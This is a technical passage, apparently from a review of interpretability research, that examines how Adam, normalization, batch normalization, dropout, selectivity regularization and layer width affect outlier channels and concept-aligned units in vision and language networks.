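The outliers thus follow the coordinates of the weights, much as activations followed the rotated nonlinearity in Bird's autoencoders. This made Adam the leading explanation, but Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all rotations alike. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, though Caples and Neuhaus do not establish how.

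He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested optimizers on larger language models and on images. They used a different kurtosis, based on each channel's root-mean-square value over many inputs, sⱼ:

kurtosis = mean(sⱼ⁴) / mean(sⱼ²)²

The measure is 1 if all channels are equally strong and equals the number of channels if one dominates completely. With 768 channels, a single channel 20 times as strong as the others gives a value of about 91.

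Gradient descent trains transformers slowly, so He and colleagues trained language models with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from the gradients. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) prove in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that such methods can make the learned result independent of a rotation of the data. In the table of optimizer tests, the first row uses excess kurtosis and the others use the channel measure, so only values in the same row are comparable.

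| Network and task | With Adam | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 million parameters, language | Above 100 | About 0 (gradient descent with momentum) |
| Transformer, 125 million parameters, language | 61.4 | 5.1 (SOAP) |
| Six-layer MLP, CIFAR-10 images | Peaks near 40 in single layers | Lower than with Adam (gradient descent) |
| ViT-B, ImageNet images | Peaks near 20, then falls sharply | Not tested |

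The CIFAR-10 test shows that Adam can produce stronger channels in an image network too. The network had residual connections and normalization but no attention, and it learned about as fast with gradient descent as with Adam. With gradient descent, its kurtosis fell during training.

In the vision transformer, however, the effect was mild and temporary. He and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet labels for 150 epochs with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Kurtosis, averaged over the layers, peaked at about 20 early in training and ended below that of a block they had designed to prevent outliers. Language models of similar size reached far higher values. They call the experiment preliminary and conclude that neither the architecture nor the optimizer explains the difference between images and language.

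This makes Adam a less likely cause of Robinson and Bonner's result but doesn't rule it out. ViT-B was trained on labels, which gave less specialized units in the brain comparison. Outliers may persist under self-supervised training or CLIP. But if all of Robinson and Bonner's transformers were trained with Adam or a close variant, as is common, the optimizer alone can't explain why those models differed from one another.

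### What normalization contributes

The blocks' normalization step is another possible source of special axes. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's channel values and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each channel by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. The next linear layer can absorb the scales and constants. Subtracting the mean singles out only the direction along which all channels are equal, not the 768 separate axes.

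Experiments on language models also indicate that normalization doesn't choose the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same way however the activations are rotated, and the extreme values remained or became slightly more extreme. Comparing several versions of normalization, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis in the simplest, which has no learned scales.

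He and colleagues greatly reduced outliers by removing the usual normalization before attention and the MLP. Their design keeps training stable by other means, such as normalizing the queries and keys. In language models with 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis, a measure of outliers, exceeded 600 in the standard design but stayed below 10 in the new one, at the same loss.

An identity that He and colleagues derive helps to explain how normalization can matter without choosing the axes. For n inputs and d channels, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1,

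n²d × kurtosis + C = S

S is the sum of the squared dot products between the activation vectors of all pairs of inputs, including each input with itself. It is large when different inputs produce similar vectors. C is the corresponding sum for pairs of different channels, so it is large when channels vary together. A rotation preserves the dot products between activation vectors, so it leaves S unchanged and only changes how S is divided between kurtosis and C.

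For example, suppose two inputs both produce the vector (1, 1). The two channels have the same value for both inputs, so kurtosis is 1 and C is 8. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both inputs produce (1.41, 0). Kurtosis is now 2, the maximum for two channels, and C is 0. The total, S, is 16 in both cases.

In the models that He and colleagues trained with Adam, the layers with extreme outliers were those where different inputs produced the most similar vectors. Normalization appears to encourage this similarity, which raises S, while Adam puts more of the total on single channels. SOAP and a related method produced even more similar vectors than Adam but much lower kurtosis, so C made up a larger share of the total. He and colleagues suggest that this combination of normalization and optimizer causes the extreme outliers in language models.

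### Large channels and concept detectors

An outlier channel has unusually large values, whereas a concept-aligned unit is active where its concept appears. A channel with the value 20 on every patch of every image carries no information about the images' content, and its large values would not raise its Network Dissection score. A good dog detector may have ordinary values.

The channel kurtosis used by He and colleagues can't detect concept alignment. If each of 768 units matched a different concept perfectly and all were equally strong on average, it would be 1, its minimum. The kurtosis used by Elhage and colleagues would be high in such a layer, since few units would be active on any one patch, but it is also high when a few channels are always large. The low final values in ViT-B therefore don't rule out concept-aligned units in the residual stream, and the high values in language models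 aren't evidence for them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that the features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier channels, but these also come from language models.

A direct test would train the same vision transformer with Adam and with an optimizer that treats all rotations alike, then count concept detectors in the residual stream before and after rotation. None of these studies ran that test. In the closest evidence on named concepts, Godfrey and colleagues found more concept-aligned units after rotating a ConvNeXt. If training made the original axes special, it did not do so by aligning them with concepts.

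## Batch normalization and dropout

In the AlexNets that researchers tested in 2017 and 2018, batch normalization weakened the match between units and concepts, and the effect of dropout depended on which layer it was applied to. One might have expected both methods to strengthen the match, because they depend on the choice of axes. Batch normalization rescales each unit by its own statistics, and dropout switches individual units off at random. Adam can also single out axes, because it rescales the update of each weight separately.

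### Two operations on single units

Batch normalization usually sits between a layer's weights and its nonlinearity. It turns the value xᵢ of unit i into

yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the unit's mean and variance over the current batch of training images and, in a convolutional layer, over all locations. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γᵢ and βᵢ, which set the unit's new spread and mean. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics.

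Dropout usually comes after the nonlinearity and turns the activation aᵢ into

yᵢ = mᵢaᵢ / (1 − p)

At each training step, mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, independently for each unit. Dividing mᵢaᵢ by 1 − p keeps its average value at aᵢ. In a convolutional layer, channel dropout sets a channel to zero at all locations. No units are dropped after training.

Rotating a layer's activations first changes the effect of both batch normalization and dropout. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Batch normalization with γ = 1 leaves their variances unchanged. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, so batch normalization would shrink the first axis and stretch the second to give both a variance of 1. With dropout, if the activation is (3, 0), dropping the first unit removes everything and dropping the second removes nothing.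 After the same rotation, the activation is (2.12, 2.12), and dropping either coordinate removes half of the squared length.

Both operations therefore single out the unit axes, but only through training. In a network without other nonlinearities, one could rotate a batch-normalized layer, set each γᵢ and βᵢ to the standard deviation and mean of the new coordinate so that the rotated values pass through unchanged, and undo the rotation in the next weights. But training usually starts with every γᵢ at 1 and every βᵢ at 0, and each gradient step depends on the statistics of individual units. Dropout has no effect on the finished network's computation. Both operations create a privileged basis under the definition that includes the training procedure.

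### Six AlexNets trained on scenes

To measure how such choices affect concept alignment, Zhou and colleagues trained variants of a baseline AlexNet on Places205 and ran Network Dissection on conv5. Three variants repeated the baseline with new random starting weights. A fourth omitted the dropout that AlexNet normally has in its fully connected layers, and a fifth added batch normalization at every convolutional layer. Accuracy in the table is the share of validation images for which the correct scene received the highest score among the 205 scenes.

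| Variant | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats of the baseline | About 50.0% each | Similar numbers, total and unique |
| No dropout in the fully connected layers | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization | 50.5% | Significantly fewer |

They present the counts as a bar chart and describe the fall under batch normalization without giving a percentage. The most accurate variant had the fewest detectors, though the accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point.

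The repeats show roughly how much the counts vary by chance, which makes the fall under batch normalization more credible. However, the other two conditions appear to have only one network each. Zhou and colleagues also write that the similar counts match earlier findings on convergent learning. But two networks can each have 40 object detectors without any matching units, so the repeats support only the claim that the level of concept alignment is stable.

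Batch normalization can't have lowered the counts directly. Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit, and if γᵢ is positive, rescaling and shifting the unit moves this threshold along with the activations, so the active region and the IoU stay the same. Merging a trained batch normalization layer into the weights of the convolution before it produces an ordinary AlexNet with the same predictions and detectors. The two kinds of network can therefore compute the same functions, and the difference in detectors must come from the different weights that training finds.

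### Does batch normalization let the axes rotate?

Zhou and colleagues' intuition is that the fall occurs because batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which lets a network easily rotate the axes of its layers during training. The effect would then resemble that of a random rotation, which removed 80% of the unique detectors from a trained conv5 layer.

Whitening, in the strict sense, is the operation

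z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Σ is the matrix of the units' variances and covariances. It gives every unit a variance of 1 and also removes all correlations between units. The covariance matrix of z is the identity, and a rotation Q leaves it unchanged, because Q I Qᵀ = I. After whitening, then, variances and correlations no longer distinguish one set of perpendicular axes from another.

Batch normalization equalizes the units' variances but, unlike whitening, doesn't remove their correlations. In the example of two units with a correlation of 0.9, the rotated axes still have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 after batch normalization, so they remain distinguishable from the unit axes, which both have a variance of 1. Batch normalization comes close to whitening only in a layer whose units are nearly uncorrelated. AlexNet's conv5 may be far from that, judging by the redundancy that Dey and colleagues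 found in another of the network's layers.

Even if batch normalization truly whitened the activations, their axes could not be rotated arbitrarily without changing what the network computes. A ReLU normally follows, so the symmetry argument applies with or without batch normalization.

The rotation hypothesis also makes two predictions that can be checked against later experiments on other networks. First, if training with batch normalization left a layer in an arbitrary rotation, rotating it again should not reduce the number of concept-aligned units. But Godfrey and colleagues found in 2022 that rotation did reduce the number in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization throughout. Second, separately trained networks should end up in unrelated rotations, so their units should match no better than rotated axes. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2025 that the units of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50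 match better than rotated axes in nearly every layer. These results rule out the idea that batch normalization makes the axes arbitrary, but it could still weaken their alignment with concepts.

Godfrey and colleagues removed a ReLU from each block of their other ResNet-50, and its units matched concepts no more often than rotated axes did. This network presumably kept its batch normalization. If so, rescaling each channel was not enough to align the units with concepts at that point in the network.

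The most direct test of whether batch normalization merely turns concepts away from the unit axes would be to rotate conv5 of the batch-normalized AlexNet. Bau and colleagues' project page lists five rotated versions of the Places205 AlexNet but none of the batch-normalized one. If batch normalization had only rotated the concepts, the original axes would match them little better than random ones, and some other rotation would recover the lost detectors. If neither were true, the network would have learned different features.

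### Choosing the rotation with labels

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use true whitening and get the opposite result for concept alignment. They replace a batch normalization layer with the operation

y = Qᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

which whitens the layer and then rotates it. They collect sample images for a set of chosen concepts, such as "bed" or "airplane", and train the rotation Q so that each concept's samples get large values on one particular axis. The whitening makes this easier, because uncorrelated axes can each represent a different concept without sharing much of their variation.

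Whitening, which removes correlations between units, is therefore compatible with strong concept alignment, as long as something selects a suitable rotation. In a concept whitening layer, labelled examples select the rotation, but in an ordinary network the nonlinearity and the task have to do so. Because a concept whitening layer is trained to align its units with concepts, its alignment does not explain why units in ordinary networks match concepts.

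### Deep networks with batch normalization and many detectors

Networks can have many concept detectors even with batch normalization. In the comparison of architectures by Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 had the most unique detectors, and both use it. (In DenseNet-161, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.) VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which were originally designed without batch normalization, followed in that order.

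*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, reports the number of object detectors in AlexNet and ResNet. The counts cover only objects, and the shares are calculated from the size of each network's last convolutional layer.

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Share of all units | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
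| AlexNet | Places | 81 of 256 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 of 2,048 | 38% | 84 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 19% | 21 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 42% | 75 |

A network can thus use batch normalization in every block and still have more than a third of its last-layer units detect objects. But comparing ResNet-152 with AlexNet can't isolate the effect of batch normalization, because ResNet-152 is also far deeper, has eight times as many units in the layer, and adds each block's input to its output. Any of these differences could raise the counts by more than batch normalization lowers them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) raise a similar objection to comparing absolute counts across networks of different depth and size.

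Among these studies, the AlexNet pair from 2017 is the only controlled comparison of how batch normalization affects the number of concept detectors. Repeating the comparison with ResNet-152 would be difficult, because such deep networks are hard to train without batch normalization. VGG-16 would be a better candidate, since it can be trained with or without it. The AlexNet result doesn't carry over to many newer vision networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, because they use LayerNorm instead.

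### Units that carry information about more classes

Two studies from 2018 found that batch normalization also makes units less specialized for the network's output classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, with little change in accuracy. In all the layers tested, removing a single unit then reduced accuracy on the class it affected most by less than in the baseline network.

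Morcos and colleagues used an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained four copies with batch normalization and four without, then switched off more and more units in random order. The networks with batch normalization kept their accuracy for longer. They also measured each unit's class selectivity with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it prefers, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all. Without batch normalization, a large fraction of the units had high selectivity. With it, selectivity was much lower, but the mutual information between units and classes, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, was higher.

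A less selective unit can carry more information about the class. Suppose there are four equally common classes. A unit that outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for the other three has a selectivity of 1, but its output shows only whether the image is of a dog, which provides about 0.81 bits of information. A unit that outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four classes has a selectivity of only (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33, but its output identifies the class, which provides 2 bits. Batch normalization appears to move units towards the second kind.

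The index also depends on a unit's general level of activity. If a unit averages 2 for its preferred class and 0.5 for the rest, its selectivity is 0.6. Adding 1 to all its activations lowers this to 0.33, though the unit distinguishes the classes as well as before. Part of the fall in selectivity could therefore come from units being active more often. This wouldn't explain the loss of detectors in AlexNet, since a constant shift doesn't affect IoU. It wouldn't explain the rise in mutual information either.

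How often a unit is active could still influence what it learns. With the usual starting values, batch normalization centres every unit on zero, which is ReLU's threshold, so each unit is active at roughly half of all locations. Without batch normalization, a unit's values can drift until it is rarely active. Morcos and colleagues report that their networks without batch normalization had many highly selective units, as well as dead units, which are never active. Rarely active units may be more likely to come to respond to one specific thing. This is a conjecture, because the learned βᵢ can also make a unit rarely active under batch normalization, and neither study relates how often a unit is active to the concepts it matches.

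A layer gains more from good axes if each of its ReLUs is zero for some inputs and active for others, and batch normalization puts every unit in that state at the start of training. If the conjecture is right, batch normalization might therefore make the unit axes more important to the network while making the units harder to match to concepts.

The tests with class labels also don't establish that concepts have stopped aligning with single units. Morcos and colleagues removed units but not random directions, so the greater robustness could mean that information is spread over more axes or that the whole layer is more redundant. Their term "single directions" explicitly includes weighted combinations of units, and they note that they measured selectivity only for classes.

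From their data, they also suspected that highly selective units may harm a network. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective a unit was, the less its removal raised the error (a rank correlation of −0.43). This correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found the same for overall accuracy in AlexNet, but removing more selective units there did more damage to the worst-hit class. Concept alignment also predicted this damage, though less strongly than class selectivity did, which would be expected if concept-aligned units contribute to several classes.

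### What dropout makes cheaper

For dropout, one can calculate how it affects a simple readout of a layer. Suppose the next layer estimates a target value t as a weighted sum of activations, s = Σ wᵢaᵢ. With dropout, the sum becomes

s̃ = Σ wᵢmᵢaᵢ / (1 − p)

Each factor mᵢ/(1 − p) has an average of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The average of s̃ is therefore still s, but s̃ varies from one training step to the next. Since the units drop out independently, their variances add up, and the average squared error is

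average of (t − s̃)² = (t − s)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²aᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error without dropout. The second acts as a penalty on large contributions from single units.

With p = 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1. A unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6 to the sum and 3² × 2² = 36 to the penalty. If the layer has two identical copies of this unit, the readout can give each a weight of 1.5. They still contribute 6 in total, but the penalty falls to 2 × 1.5² × 2² = 18. With k copies, it is 36/k. The dropout penalty therefore depends on the choice of axes, but it is also lower when the same information is stored on several of them.

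Dropout favours turning a feature away from the axes if this spreads it onto an unused unit. The feature in the example would have the same lower penalty of 18 if a 45-degree rotation spread it over two units, one of which had been unused. In a layer without unused units, the saving disappears. Averaged over all images, the penalty is p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ² × (mean of aᵢ²). If all units have the same mean squared activation in both coordinate systems, the penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation preserves. Spreading a bed feature over two units makes its readout more reliable on images with beds, but these units also carry other features, and when those are active, dropout causes errors in the bed readout even if there is no bed.

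These two kinds of error don't affect a classifier's loss equally. A false hint of a bed does little harm in an image that is clearly a beach, but losing the only evidence for a bed can make the network miss a bedroom. At 50% dropout, a feature on a single unit disappears in half of all training steps, while a feature spread over eight units disappears completely in only one step out of 256. Dropout therefore creates pressure to spread evidence over several units, even when the network has no units to spare.

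Morcos and colleagues tested a related prediction. They expected a network to make only as many copies as dropout requires, and so to withstand losing about that fraction of its units but no more. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on correct labels and others on random labels, which a network can only memorize. Removing units barely reduced training accuracy until the fraction removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels than in those trained on correct labels. Networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three rates, so the dropout rate alone doesn't determine how widely a network spreads its information.

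### Dropout at conv5 and dropout above it

The effect of dropout on concept detectors depends on which units it switches off. Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied 50% channel dropout to conv5 itself, in addition to the usual dropout in the first two fully connected layers. In the no-dropout variant from 2017, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues removed dropout only from the fully connected layers:

```
baseline:          conv5 ------------> fc6 -> DROPOUT -> fc7 -> DROPOUT -> fc8
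no dropout:        conv5 ------------> fc6 ------------> fc7 ------------> fc8
channel dropout:   conv5 -> DROPOUT -> fc6 -> DROPOUT -> fc7 -> DROPOUT -> fc8
```

With channel dropout at conv5, accuracy was 2% lower than in the baseline. Removing any single conv5 unit from the trained network did much less damage to the class it affected most, so the evidence for each class was spread over more units. Network Dissection also matched far fewer units to concepts.

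Even without channel dropout, the baseline relies on a small group of units for each class. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the most important units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five units and by more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Dropout at conv5 appears to enlarge the group or make its units more interchangeable.

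The total number of detectors in conv5 fell, so many units must have stopped matching any labelled concept well enough. Exact copying of detectors would have lowered only the number of unique ones. One likely reason for the fall is that units came to respond to mixtures, each carrying part of the evidence for several concepts. Another is that the network with channel dropout had learned less. Only half of its conv5 units were available at any training step, and its lower accuracy suggests that it might have needed longer training or a wider layer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

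Dropout in the fully connected layers does not directly affect conv5. Every conv5 unit passes on its value at every training step, so the layer does not need duplicate units. Dropout still seems to have helped object detectors form, since removing it left conv5 with fewer of them and more texture detectors. Dropout may help by making memorization harder. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with higher dropout rates took longer to fit random labels and fitted them less well. Without dropout, AlexNet's large fully connected layers might recognize individual training photographs from details of their texture, which would reduce the benefit of learning objects in conv5. Zhou and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

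The same pattern appears in conv4, where removing single units did more damage to particular classes with channel dropout at conv5 than in the baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues interpret this as compensation. So in both experiments, dropout was associated with more specialized units in the layer beneath it, and at conv5 also with less specialized units in the layer it acted on. The pattern rests on two comparisons between AlexNets, and specialization was measured by object detectors in one and by damage to classes in the other.

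This distinction also affects how one should describe AlexNet's unusual number of aligned units. The baseline in both studies already used dropout, but only above the layer where the researchers counted detectors. A claim that dropout increases or decreases concept alignment is unclear unless one also states where dropout was applied and where alignment was measured.

### Training directly for or against selectivity

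Batch normalization and dropout change many things at once, so they are indirect ways to learn whether a network benefits from specialized units. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed class selectivity directly. They averaged the selectivity index over the units of each layer and then over the layers, and added the result to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

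Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. The experiment used 20 networks for each setting, each trained from different random starting weights.

In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, average selectivity without the extra term was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, but accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, 0.1, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

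Reducing selectivity helped other networks less, but it also did little harm. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average selectivity of 0.22. Leavitt and Morcos could reduce this by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop in accuracy. In a network similar to VGG-16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The results also held for other measures, including mutual information, so they don't depend on the index's sensitivity to a unit's general activity.

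Earlier studies had mostly removed units from trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos point out that this can show that a trained network relies on its selective units, but not that it had to learn them. Removal can also understate the importance of a property that several units share. They report that Kanda and others replicated the weak or negative relation between selectivity and performance in 2020. Amjad and others had confirmed it in 2018 when they removed single units, but found signs that selectivity helped when they removed many units together. Training with the extra term avoids this dispute because each network can adapt to the level of selectivity that the term encourages.

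Class selectivity differs from concept alignment, however. The extra term would affect a unit that responds to a single dog breed much more than a snow detector that contributes to many scene classes, because the snow detector already has low selectivity. Networks can do without class-selective units, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that they can also do without concept-aligned ones. The retraining test on AlexNet's rotated activations is more direct evidence that they can.

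A network could also satisfy the extra term by rotating its selectivity away from the unit axes. Single units would then look unselective, but certain combinations of them would be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers and gives the same result however either is rotated. If the extra term had only rotated the layers, networks trained with it would be as similar to ordinary networks as to one another. At nearly every setting, they were less similar to ordinary networks than to one another, so the term had done more than rotate the layers.

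For the second check, they searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. These combinations were always more selective than the individual units, as expected, since they were chosen for selectivity. But their selectivity fell as the term became stronger, which suggests that training had reduced selectivity in the layer as a whole.

The final two convolutional layers were an exception in both ResNets, with their most selective combinations about equally selective at every setting. This is partly unavoidable. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged channels, so a network that classifies well must have directions in that layer that separate the classes. If the units in these two layers became less selective, as units did on average, the selective directions there may have rotated away from the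 unit axes. Most counts of concept detectors also come from a network's last convolutional layer.

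## Network width

A wider layer has more units that could match a concept, so it should contain more concept detectors even if each unit is no more likely to match one. Extra width may also raise each unit's chance of a match. If units respond to mixtures of concepts because the layer has too few units, widening it should help to separate the concepts.

### AlexNet with a wider conv5

Bau and colleagues tried a wider AlexNet in a preliminary experiment in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues extended it. The wider network, AlexNet-GAP-Wide, has no fully connected layers and has 768 units in conv5 instead of 256. It averages each conv5 channel over all locations, a step called global average pooling (GAP), and computes the class scores directly from the 768 averages. AlexNet-GAP-WideAll also triples the number of units in conv2, conv3 and conv4, but leaves conv1 unchanged. Both networks learned to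 classify scenes from Places365.

GAP-Wide was only about 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard AlexNet, and GAP-WideAll was about 0.5 points more accurate. But GAP-Wide had many more unique detectors in conv5, and GAP-WideAll had more throughout its convolutional layers. The total number of detectors in conv5 also rose. Zhou and colleagues then widened conv5 to 1,024 and 2,048 units but found no significant further increase in unique detectors.

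GAP-Wide almost certainly had fewer unique detectors per unit than a standard AlexNet. The scale of the bar chart in the 2017 paper ends at 120 unique detectors, so GAP-Wide's 768 units had at most 120, or 0.16 per unit. Bau and colleagues counted detectors for 40 different objects in conv5 of a standard AlexNet, which gives the same ratio even before its texture and scene detectors are included.

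The step from 256 to 768 units also removed the fully connected layers and the dropout that acts on them. Removing dropout alone changed the mix of detectors in the earlier AlexNet comparison. The new output stage, which averages over locations, could also have an effect. Averaging treats all rotations of the channels alike, so it adds no extra pressure for features to align with units, but it discards their position in the image, which may change which features are useful. A 256-unit network with the same output stage would separate these effects from width, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one. Their comparison of 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units avoids the problem if all three networks share the new design, as they appear to. The plateau is therefore better evidence about width than the initial rise.

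### How much of the plateau is counting

Suppose that 100 concepts are available and that each aligned unit matches one of them at random, with equal chances. The probability that none of N aligned units matches a particular concept is 0.99 to the power N. The expected number of unique detectors is therefore

100 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

With 100 aligned units, this gives about 63 unique detectors; with 300, about 95; and with 800, nearly all 100. Each new unit is as likely as the earlier ones to match a concept, but most of the new detectors duplicate existing ones.

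These numbers of aligned units are realistic for the widths in the experiment. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, lists the conv5 detectors of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Of the 256 units, 99 pass the cut-off, and they cover 61 different concepts. The formula predicts 63 concepts for 99 aligned units, but the close match is partly luck, because the total of 100 concepts used in the formula was a round number. If the same share of units, 39%, were aligned at every width, the layers with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units would have about 300, 400 and 800 aligned units.

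Units aren't equally likely to match every concept. On the same results page, at least six units match trees and five match grass, but under the formula's assumptions a concept would seldom have five units. The table therefore adds a variant in which 20 common concepts attract 80% of the aligned units and 80 rare ones attract the other 20%.

| Units in conv5 | Aligned units, at 39% | Unique detectors, equal chances | Unique detectors, common and rare concepts |
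|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 768 | 300 | 95 | 62 |
| 1,024 | 400 | 98 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 800 | 100 | 89 |

If all concepts are equally likely to appear, the count levels off where Zhou and colleagues saw it level off. If some concepts are common and others rare, the count rises by more than 40% between 768 and 2,048 units, because it takes more units for the rare ones to appear. Counting alone can therefore produce the observed plateau, but only if the concepts' chances are not too unequal. If they are very unequal, something else must have stopped the rise.

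Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may be able to separate only a limited number of factors in its images, or only a limited number of separate concepts may help it classify scenes. Both explanations concern the size of the pool from which detectors come. That size is an input to the counting model, so the model can explain why the curve flattens but not why it flattens at a particular height. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so the labels allow far more than 100.

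ResNet-152 detected 84 different objects after training on scenes, so a scene classifier can form many more object detectors than AlexNet does. If the widest AlexNets detected far fewer than 84 objects, AlexNet itself probably limited the number, but if they detected nearly that many, the limit may have come from the task.

The total number of detectors would be a simple test of the counting explanation. If units keep matching concepts at the same rate, the total should rise by a factor of about 2.7 from 768 to 2,048 units while the number of unique detectors stays flat. If AlexNet has run out of features that match concepts, the total should level off too. But Zhou and colleagues describe only the number of unique concepts for the 1,024- and 2,048-unit layers.

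The model also illustrates their warning that the unique count may favour large networks. Its units are equally likely to match a concept at every width, yet the wider layers have more unique detectors. Dividing by the number of units creates the opposite bias. In the equal-chances column, the ratio falls from 0.25 at 256 units to 0.12 at 768 and 0.05 at 2,048, though the units are no worse. Testing whether width makes individual units more likely to match concepts requires the share of all units that pass the cut-off. For the standard AlexNet, this share is at least 32%, because its 81 object detectors alone make up that much. For GAP-Wide, it is at most 52%, because the 2017 chart of total detectors ends at 400. Given these limits, the share could rise, fall or stay the same in the wider network.

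### Why superposition would make width matter

Superposition gives a reason to expect that share to rise. In their 2022 toy models, Elhage and colleagues had a small network compress a list of features x into fewer hidden values and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The smallest case has two features and one hidden value. With weights of 1 and −1 and a bias b of zero, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If only the second is active, with strength 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the reconstruction is (0, 0.5), which is also correct. Errors occur when both are active. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the reconstruction (0.3, 0), which is off by 0.5 for each feature.

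Whether two features are better off sharing one hidden value depends on how often both are active. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its strength is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Storing both features in one hidden value then gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average value of the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it, while at p = 0.9 it is 0.27 with sharing and about 0.10 without it.

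With a second hidden value, the network in this model can store both features perfectly, so they no longer need to share one. For the separated features to lie on individual units, the hidden layer also needs a nonlinearity that singles out the unit axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden units and found that features that were often active tended to get a unit each, while rarely active features shared polysemantic units.

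How much widening a real layer improves alignment depends on how many features the layer could use. With 300 useful features, going from 256 units to 768 would provide enough units for every feature, and the share of aligned units should rise. With 10,000 useful features of gradually declining importance, 768 units would still be far too few. The wider layer would store additional features instead of separating the ones it already had, and most units could remain polysemantic. Nobody knows how many useful features there are for photographs, although Klindt and colleagues think the number is generally larger than the number of units in a network.

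Klindt and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the early ResNet-50 layer where they compared units with cluster centres. They grouped its activation vectors into 128, 256 or 512 clusters, and the centres' scores on the interpretability index didn't depend on the number of clusters. The layer therefore had at least 512 directions with coherent top images, twice as many as it has units. They also split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, and searched for directions in each. The directions from the two halves scored equally well, which suggests that units with mixed responses still carry coherent information together.

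Both results fit superposition, but could also occur without it. Dividing a collection of small photographs into 512 groups instead of 128 will produce coherent-looking groups whether or not the network stores 512 features. Klindt and colleagues had already found that cluster centres outscored units even in an untrained network. They tested only one network width, so their results don't show whether adding units would have separated the mixtures.

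### Mixed units without a shortage

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) argue that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has more than enough units to give each feature its own. A network's random starting weights can by chance favour the same unit for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections, and the unit ends up representing both features. This mechanism and superposition can operate in the same network, so Lecomte and colleagues don't claim that one replaces the other.

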